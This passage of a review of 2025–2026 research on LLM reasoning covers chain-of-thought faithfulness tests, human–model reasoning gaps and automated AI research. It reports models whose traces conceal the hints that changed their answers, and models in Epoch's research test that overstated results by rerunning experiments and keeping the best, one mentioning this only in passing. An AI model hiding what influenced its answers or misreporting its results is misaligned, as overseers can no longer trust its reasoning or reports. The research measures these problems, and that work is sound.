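Li and colleagues also examined which elements of reasoning 1,598 papers on LLM reasoning deliberately target. They found that 58% of the papers target context awareness, 54% verification and 46% sequential organisation, but only 13% target self-awareness and 9% backward chaining. They argue that researchers concentrate on behaviour that is easy to measure.

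As they acknowledge, the percentages describe their search results, not the field as a whole. They ran a separate search for each element and took 100 papers from each search. A hundred papers are about 6% of the final collection, so the search for backward chaining alone could have supplied most of the 9% reported for it. GPT-4.1 labelled the papers, and its agreement with two human labellers on a sample was only moderate.

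The figures also give mixed support to the idea that models lack the elements of reasoning that researchers neglect. Self-awareness fits this idea, but context awareness does not, because it was the most studied element and still among the rarest in the models' traces.

### Does a trace mention what influenced the answer?

The comparisons so far have treated traces as if they were faithful records of what produced the answers. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can fully reconstruct the computation inside a large model. Researchers therefore introduce a known influence and check whether the trace mentions it.

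Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, illustrate the test with a question about which culture people used to call the temple-mound builders. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers the question on its own and correctly picks A, Mississippian.
2. The researchers add a hint, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B", and ask again.
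3. They keep the case only if the model switches to B, Hohokam.
4. Another model reads the trace and judges whether it says that the professor's opinion changed the answer.

The score is the share of switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint. In these experiments, models changed their answers for no apparent reason 1–5% of the time, while hints typically changed 10–30% of answers. If 3% of answers would have changed anyway and 15% changed with the hint, up to a fifth of the switches might not have been caused by the hint, and even a perfectly faithful model could score as low as 80%.

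Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 with six types of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended it to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. In one type of hint, Young told the model that it had chosen a certain answer in an earlier conversation, and in another, Young presented the answer as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

| Model | Study | Hint | Acknowledged (%) |
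|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | Chua and Evans | Professor's opinion | 7 |
| R1 | Chua and Evans | Professor's opinion | 59 |
| R1 | Chua and Evans | Black square beside the hinted answer | 25 |
| R1 | Yanda Chen and colleagues | Six types | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yanda Chen and colleagues | Six types | 25 |
| R1 | Young | Five types | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | Five types | 89.9 |
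| GPT-OSS-120B | Young | Five types | 84.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Young | Five types | 68.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | Five types | 39.7 |

R1 scored almost twice as high overall in Young's test as in Yanda Chen and colleagues'. Young suggests that the hints in *Lie to Me* were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that the judges applied different standards. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether each trace depended on the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, it found that 53.9% did. A second method, which first searched for phrases such as "professor said", gave 97.3% for the same traces. It also moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first. These percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models within a study than for measuring how faithful a model is.

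Chua and Evans found that reasoning models acknowledged most hints far more often than ordinary models did. They suggest this may be because developers train ordinary models with a second network that scores the whole response, including the reasoning, and may score a tidy justification higher than an admission of outside influence. When they had GPT-4o play that role, it gave unfaithful responses higher scores. In Young's results, model size explained little, and the type of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints about unauthorised access but only 35.5% of those about their own supposed earlier answer. They seem more likely to mention a hint that looks improper than one that appeals to consistency.

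Young also compared the traces with the final answers that users see. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt told models to select exactly one answer, and a response that only names an option would not be expected to mention hints. The gap still matters because users who see only the answer would usually not learn of the hint.

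### What unfaithful traces mean for the comparison

Unfaithfulness could explain part of the coherence that Li and colleagues found in wrong traces. In the temple-mound example, an unfaithful trace stated that the Hohokam culture was associated with the mounds and picked B, which was wrong. The trace was coherent but did not mention the professor. Someone labelling it with the 28 elements would record a consistent argument from knowledge, although the model had deferred to the professor.

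People's spoken reasoning is also an imperfect record, since they leave steps out and may not know what influenced them. Psychologists have dealt with this by checking what people say against an independent record of what they did. Without such a check, a difference between people's and models' traces may come from how they reason or from what they put into words. Models' low self-awareness on hard cases could mean that they don't monitor themselves, or that they do so without writing it down. Conversely, R1 may do little monitoring even though it often states its confidence.

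Researchers can test whether a trace affects the answer more directly in models than in people, because they can edit what a model has written. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted thoughts into models' traces, such as one saying that the model should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. It then checked whether the model left Einstein out and whether it disclosed the reason. The inserted thoughts affected the answers, but the models did not disclose this influence. Written reasoning can therefore influence an answer, although Kambhampati's laboratory found a task on which wrong or irrelevant traces did no harm.

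Li and colleagues propose applying this kind of test to one element at a time. A researcher could change the result of a verification step from "correct" to "incorrect" and see whether the model revises its answer. If it did, the drop in checking before wrong answers would be evidence about how models reason; otherwise, the drop would describe only how they write.

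## Which gaps between models and people do surveys report, and which remain?

Surveys also list tasks on which models do worse than people. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Peiyang Song, Pengrui Han and Noah Goodman, February 2026) has the fullest list. Most of the experiments it cites tested models from 2025 or earlier, so later tests are needed to show which gaps remain. People also make mistakes on several of these tasks, and a model's failure counts as a gap only if people do better.

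### How the survey classifies failures

Song and colleagues classify failures in two ways at once, starting with the type of reasoning that failed. They separate embodied reasoning, which depends on interacting with the physical world, from non-embodied reasoning. They divide the non-embodied type into informal reasoning, which covers intuitive and social judgement, and formal reasoning, which follows explicit rules, as in logic, mathematics and code.

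They then ask what kind of failure it was:

- **Fundamental failures** come from a model's architecture or training and affect many tasks. For example, a model trained on "A is B" may be unable to infer "B is A".
- **Application-specific limitations** appear in a particular domain, as when a model misjudges what a character in a story believes.
- **Robustness issues** are successes that small changes can undo, as when a model picks a different answer after someone reorders the options.

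These classes overlap because "fundamental" describes the cause of a failure and "robustness" describes a pattern in the results. The survey puts cognitive biases in both. Calling a failure fundamental is also a prediction, because if the architecture causes it, later models with the same architecture should still fail.

The table shows the state of each gap in late 2026. The visual and physical gaps, which make up most of the embodied class, have narrowed unevenly.

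| Reported gap | Do people fail too? | State |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Yes, but usually in the opposite direction | Narrowed |
| Cognitive biases | Yes, especially anchoring | Anchoring is shared, so not a gap |
| Theory of mind | Adults make some errors on simple stories | Closed on simple stories, standing on conversations when last tested |
| Reversal curse | Sometimes, with material learned in order | Standing for facts learned in training |
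| Combining facts | Yes, more often as steps increase | Narrowed |
| Learning from new experience | People forget | Narrowed within a task, standing between tasks |
| Causal understanding | Yes | Narrowed where the model can experiment |
| Open-ended research | Most attempts fail | Narrowed for running experiments, standing for inventing methods |

### Working memory and interference

Working memory is the capacity to hold and use information for a short time. Song and colleagues report that earlier information disrupts the recall of later information much more in models than in people, an effect called proactive interference. For example, if a hospital record contains forty blood-pressure readings from one day and someone asks for the current one, a model with this weakness may give a reading from the morning.

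Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of values in which new ones replaced old ones, then asked for the latest. Accuracy fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of replaced values, dropping by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that the correct value came immediately before the question, so the models did not have to search far back.

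In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) extended the test to 39 models and asked for either the first or the latest value. They gave each of 46 categories between 3 and 300 values in turn. Visual art, for example, might be "impressionism" and later "baroque". With three values per category, the models recalled about 94% of both the first and the latest values. With 300, they recalled 25% of the first values and 3% of the latest.

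The table shows average accuracy across all tested lengths, weighted on a logarithmic scale. Each percentage is the study's endurance score divided by the maximum possible score.

| Model | First value (%) | Latest value (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 66 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 95 | 91 |

All 39 models that Chattaraj and Raj tested remembered first values better than latest ones. People usually show the reverse in comparable experiments, because new information disrupts their memory of the old. However, the study did not test any people, and the longest version would require a person to follow 13,800 pairs. The results show that models and people tend to make opposite errors, but provide little evidence about which would remember more. Wang and Sun concluded that models' resistance to interference closely parallels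 human working memory, although Song and colleagues cite Wang and Sun's paper as evidence of a large gap.

The proposed cause is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates tokens to one another. Every later token can draw on the early ones, which may give early values too much influence. *Learning to Forget* adds that standard attention can't selectively suppress outdated entries. But all 39 models are transformers, and Claude 4.5 Opus did almost equally well on both questions, so the architecture alone can't explain the failure. More reasoning doesn't seem to fix the problem, since o1 ranked first on the question about first values and 35th on the one about latest values.

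Chattaraj and Raj also report that larger models are better at recalling first values but not latest ones. That finding is unreliable because the study had to estimate many model sizes, which companies keep secret. It assigned the same 2.5 trillion parameters to GPT-5 and its much smaller "mini" and "nano" versions.

The gap has narrowed for the best model in the study, which dates from 2025. Software can avoid the problem by keeping the latest values in a table outside the model.

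### Cognitive biases

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from rational judgement. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) traces research on such biases to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In anchoring, people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even an arbitrary one. In framing, people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, for example as 90 patients in 100 surviving or 10 dying.

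Song and colleagues report both biases in LLMs and suggest three causes. Models may learn the biases from human writing, the order in which transformers process text may give early information more weight, and the people who rate answers during training may pass on their own biases.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether more reasoning reduces six biases. The experiment used 30 management scenarios and seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and made 12,350 calls to them. Each scenario had a neutral version and a version with the same relevant facts plus a biasing detail. The bias score was

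s = k(μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1),

where μ_T and μ_C are the average options chosen with and without the biasing detail, n is the number of options, and k is +1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction. If an arbitrary high figure moves the average choice from option 4 to option 7 on an 11-point scale, the score is 3/10, or 0.3.

Of the six biases tested, only anchoring clearly went in the human direction. Framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment and confirmation bias leaned in the opposite direction in all seven models, though the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing. The models showed no availability bias. These reversals don't fit the idea that models simply absorb human biases from text. Later training may have taught the models to overcorrect, but the experiment did not test that.

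Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. The test of longer reasoning covered a limited range because the models used far less reasoning than the limits allowed. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 tokens when allowed 8,192, and GPT-5.1 used about 118 regardless of the limit. Asking models to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested it. This result needs repeating, because even if the instruction had no effect, anchoring would fall in all five scenarios by chance in about one in 32 experiments.

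Other studies report conflicting results on anchoring. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two that found less anchoring in reasoning models and one that found it persisted in stronger GPT models, even when the models wrote a chain of thought or were told to ignore the anchor.

Models and people both show anchoring, and people are no better at avoiding it. According to *CogBias* (2026), anchoring is one of the most robust human biases and persists even after a warning. A model with no anchoring would therefore be less like a person. On one measure of irrational judgement, Imannezhad and colleagues found violations in 18.8% of GPT-5's judgements and 58.5% of people's.

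### Theory of mind

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. Someone puts an object in a blue box and leaves, and another person moves it to a red box. The test-taker has to say where the first person will look for it. The correct answer is the blue box, because the first person doesn't know the object was moved. Children usually learn to answer correctly in early childhood.

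Song and colleagues report that GPT-4 struggled with such tasks and that small changes in wording caused large drops in accuracy. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved many standard versions but remained fragile. Anand and colleagues describe a similar result on BigToM, a set of computer-generated stories, where GPT-4's answers often followed human patterns but were inconsistent.

GPT-5 has since done much better. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a 2007 task that asks for the probability that a character will look in each container. GPT-5 gave about 100% to the container the character believed in, whether or not the story revealed where the object really was. Human adults who know the true location give it too high a probability, an error called the "curse of knowledge". GPT-4o gave the correct container 43% when the story did not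 reveal the new location and about 77% when it did.

GPT-5 outperformed adults on this task, but the task was published nearly two decades earlier and may have been in its training data. New versions are better evidence because they are less likely to have been in the training data. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested models on both established tests and newly written prompts, and concluded that reasoning makes their performance more robust.

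Tracking every belief in a longer story is harder than answering one question about it. *OmniToM* (2026) has a model first list the beliefs in a story and then label beliefs by type. On 21 stories annotated by people, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 93% of beliefs correctly, but its F1 score for listing them was only 65%. F1 falls both when a model misses beliefs and when it adds wrong ones. GPT-5 judged whether the listed beliefs matched the annotated ones, and its judgments agreed with people's about 88% of the time, so some of the shortfall may come from its errors. Turning on reasoning improved neither of Gemini's scores.

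Song and colleagues suggest that models lack the social experience from which people learn about minds. GPT-5's result shows that simple false-belief questions do not require that experience, and the gap between models and people has closed on simple stories. Conversations are harder because beliefs change as people speak. The survey reports that the best models it covered did significantly worse than people on conversations, though most of the evidence on conversations concerns models from before GPT-5.

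### The reversal curse

The reversal curse occurs when a model learns a fact in one direction but fails to use it in the other. Lukas Berglund and colleagues, who named it in 2023, found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the failure more carefully. The model is trained on a fact A R B, where R is a relation such as "is the mother of". A valid test is to give the model B and the inverse relation R⁻¹, here "is the child of", and see whether it produces A. Swapping the names without inverting the relation is not a valid test, because "Anna admires Ben" doesn't imply that Ben admires Anna, and a model that doesn't infer this is correct.

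The celebrity result could also arise because far more text is about celebrities than about their parents. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) avoids this problem by training models on controlled facts. It attributes the failure mainly to word order, since the models had learned the inverse relation and nearly all of the difference disappeared when training included both orders.

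*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) gives a possible mathematical explanation for this failure. It analyses a simplified transformer in which one block of weights stores forward links and another stores reverse links. If training contains only forward facts, the reverse block stays at zero. The correct answer to a reverse question then scores no higher than any wrong one, so a model choosing among 1,000 names would be right 0.1% of the time.

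Changing the training task helps models recall facts in reverse. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) hides parts of each fact and has the model fill them in. This works if the model sometimes has to predict the first item. In one version, reverse accuracy fell to zero when the model never had to. But even a model that could answer in both directions stored each direction as a separate entry, whereas a person might consider them one fact.

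Reasoning can partly get around the problem. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) trained a model to think before answering. When asked who fits a description, the model could propose a name, recall that person's description and check whether it matched the one in the question. This turns one reverse question into several forward ones, but it works only if the model thinks of the right name. The training improved accuracy, though the model still did worse than when the facts were in the prompt.

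Song and colleagues call the reversal trivial for people. That is true of a sentence someone has just read, but models can also reverse facts in the prompt. People have similar trouble with material they learned in a fixed order. For example, most can name the letter after P more quickly than the letter before it. The gap remains for facts that appeared in only one order in a model's training data, and a developer can close it for particular facts by adding the other order.

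### Combining facts

Some questions require a model to combine facts it already knows. Song and colleagues report that models could answer each part of a two-step question but still fail the whole question. The models did worse when questions had more steps or included irrelevant facts. Similarly, in mathematics, a model might solve the problem about Janet's eggs and a second problem separately, but fail when the second problem used Janet's earnings as one of its numbers.

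Part of such a drop is unavoidable, because errors accumulate over several steps for both models and people. A model that knows each of two facts 90% of the time would know both facts about 81% of the time, so only a score well below 81% would show that it has trouble combining them.

The survey attributes the failure to a lack of overall planning and cites research that located faults in the middle layers of the network. A model that answers immediately has to find the first fact early enough for later layers to use it. A chain of thought avoids this because the model can write the first fact down.

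*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* supports this explanation. Training a model to think improved its use of facts learned in training, especially on questions that required combining several facts. The gap has narrowed for models that reason before answering, but models that must answer immediately don't get this benefit.

### Learning from new experience

People keep learning as they work, whereas a deployed LLM's weights normally stay fixed. The model can use what is in its prompt, but it starts the next conversation without that information unless software has saved it. Continual learning means adding knowledge to the model itself over time. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the network had already learned.

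Models can often use information in a prompt more flexibly than information from training, but they don't retain it after the conversation ends. Suppose a company tells its model in January that invoices over $10,000 need two signatures. The model can apply the rule for the rest of that conversation, but in March it can do so only if someone has saved the rule and added it to the prompt. The company could train the model on the rule instead, but the model might then show the reversal curse. It might correctly state what large invoices need, yet fail to list them when asked which documents need two signatures.

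Models have improved greatly at learning within a task, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows, but they depend on software to preserve what they learn. Better notes can therefore have some of the same effect as better learning. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that a change in memory settings raised GPT-5.6's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without any change to its weights.

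Saved notes help models carry what they learn from one task to the next, which narrows the gap with people but doesn't close it. People also forget, but practice changes how they do a task, often in ways they can't describe. Skills like these are harder to record in notes than rules are.

### Causal understanding

Causal understanding means knowing what would happen if someone intervened. This can differ from what usually happens, for example when a hospital gives a drug mainly to severely ill patients.

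| Patients | Took the drug | Recovered with it | Did not take it | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mild cases | 20 | 95% | 80 | 90% |
| 100 severe cases | 80 | 50% | 20 | 40% |

Only 59% of those who took the drug recovered, compared with 80% of those who did not, so the drug looks harmful. But it helped both groups. If severity is the only relevant difference, the probability of recovery when everyone takes the drug is

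P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | drug, severity) × P(severity),

where "do" marks an intervention. This gives 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%. If nobody takes the drug, it is 65%. A reasoner who relies on association would stop the treatment, and one who understands the causes would continue it. People often confuse the two as well.

Gary Marcus argued in 2012 that deep learning lacks ways to represent causal relationships, such as those between diseases and symptoms. He quotes that argument in *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed*, his response to the survey. Song and colleagues cite work from 2024 and list causal inference among the kinds of logic models were weak at. They link some planning errors by models that control robots to the same weakness.

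One suggested cause is that text mostly records associations, though a model can also learn some causal facts from the explanations and experimental results that text contains. Working out a new causal relationship is a better test than recalling a known one. GPT-6.1-Sol scored well above chance at predicting physical outcomes in DominoBench, and the latest models work out the effects of their own actions in ARC-AGI-3 about as efficiently as people. The gap has narrowed where a model can intervene and observe the result, but success in deterministic games doesn't show that a model could find a hidden cause in hospital records.

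### Open-ended research

Research combines many of these abilities and has no answer key. Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models could independently invent a training method as good as a recent human one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the paper on this method, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

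On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for the extra time. The improvement seems to have come from existing methods that the model copied. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

Both models also overstated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments and keeping the best. If a useless method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report.

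Models that already knew about the human method still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, and Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt after several negative results. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out ideas as well as thinking of them.

The comparison is demanding because Epoch chose a paper whose method had worked. Many human projects produce nothing publishable, and Epoch did not give another team of researchers the same task and budget. So although the models did not match one successful invention, we can't tell from this result how they compare with a typical researcher.

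Sherburn (2026) recruited people to compare with models on *TasteVal*, a benchmark of eight open-ended problems in AI research. It measures how well a researcher designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the computation counts as twice as efficient.

The baseline for each problem was the best attempt by the experts assigned to it, from a group of 24. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, so it could match a result that took an expert 40 hours of GPU time in about 17. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be small. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

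The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but final performance is still doubling every 14.6 months. Both trends can hold if later experiments bring only small improvements. A model that reaches the expert's score four times faster may then use the rest of its budget to improve only slightly on that score.

*TasteVal* and Epoch's test measure different parts of research. *TasteVal* supplies the problem and the coding, while Epoch's test requires a new method, a working implementation and an honest report. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

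*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. This method rewards predicting what people did, so an excellent idea that nobody pursued would score badly. Judging proposals directly is also difficult. Anthropic estimates that safety researchers would agree with the preferences in its benchmark of research proposals 77% of the time.

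The mathematical proofs of 2026 fit this pattern, since people had already stated the problems and a program could check many of the answers. Models have become better than experts at some parts of research, but they are still worse at choosing problems and inventing methods when no quick check exists.

### Will the remaining failures disappear?

Song told Live Science, in *Not how you build a digital mind*, that progress in LLMs has been extraordinary but that "scaling alone is unlikely to resolve all reasoning failures". He thinks human-level reasoning may require new architectures, better internal models of the world and closer links to structured reasoning and physical interaction. His claim about scaling is limited, and could still be true even if every known failure disappeared, because much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, tools and better harnesses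 as well as larger models.

Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute goes further, telling Live Science that researchers have "basically found the limits of transformers" and that a chain of thought is only next-token prediction that looks like reasoning. The first claim is hard to reconcile with results from later in 2026, unless the companies had stopped using transformers without saying so. Higher scores can't settle the second claim because it is about what reasoning is.

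Marcus reads the survey as evidence that LLMs are the wrong approach, a stronger conclusion than its authors draw. He discloses that Goodman once worked with him at a startup. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), he still considers LLMs unreliable but acknowledges an argument that things are improving. His concern about reliability has held up better than his 2012 claim that deep learning had no obvious way to perform logical inferences.

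Others think each failure is limited to one generation of models and that the next will fix it, as Bubeck said of the collapse on Apple's puzzles. Many results support this view. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at its basic difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), at the evaluation organisation METR, report that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Owen and Bye also call progress exceptionally fast and say that recent models score far better on their test than models would have a year earlier.

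Both sides rely on selected cases. A survey of failures collects tasks on which models did badly, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that some types may be overrepresented. Developers are most likely to fix the failures that become famous, perhaps by training on similar examples. A model may then pass the well-known test while the underlying weakness remains.

The best reading depends on the failure. False-belief stories support the optimists, because GPT-5 solved them with no reported new kind of architecture. The reversal curse supports Song, because it comes from the order of the training text, and a larger model trained on the same one-directional facts would still lack the reverse link. Song and colleagues propose a permanent benchmark that keeps old failures, adds new ones and tests each new model on all of them. If its questions were private and regularly rewritten, it could show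 whether models had overcome a failure or had only learned the published examples.
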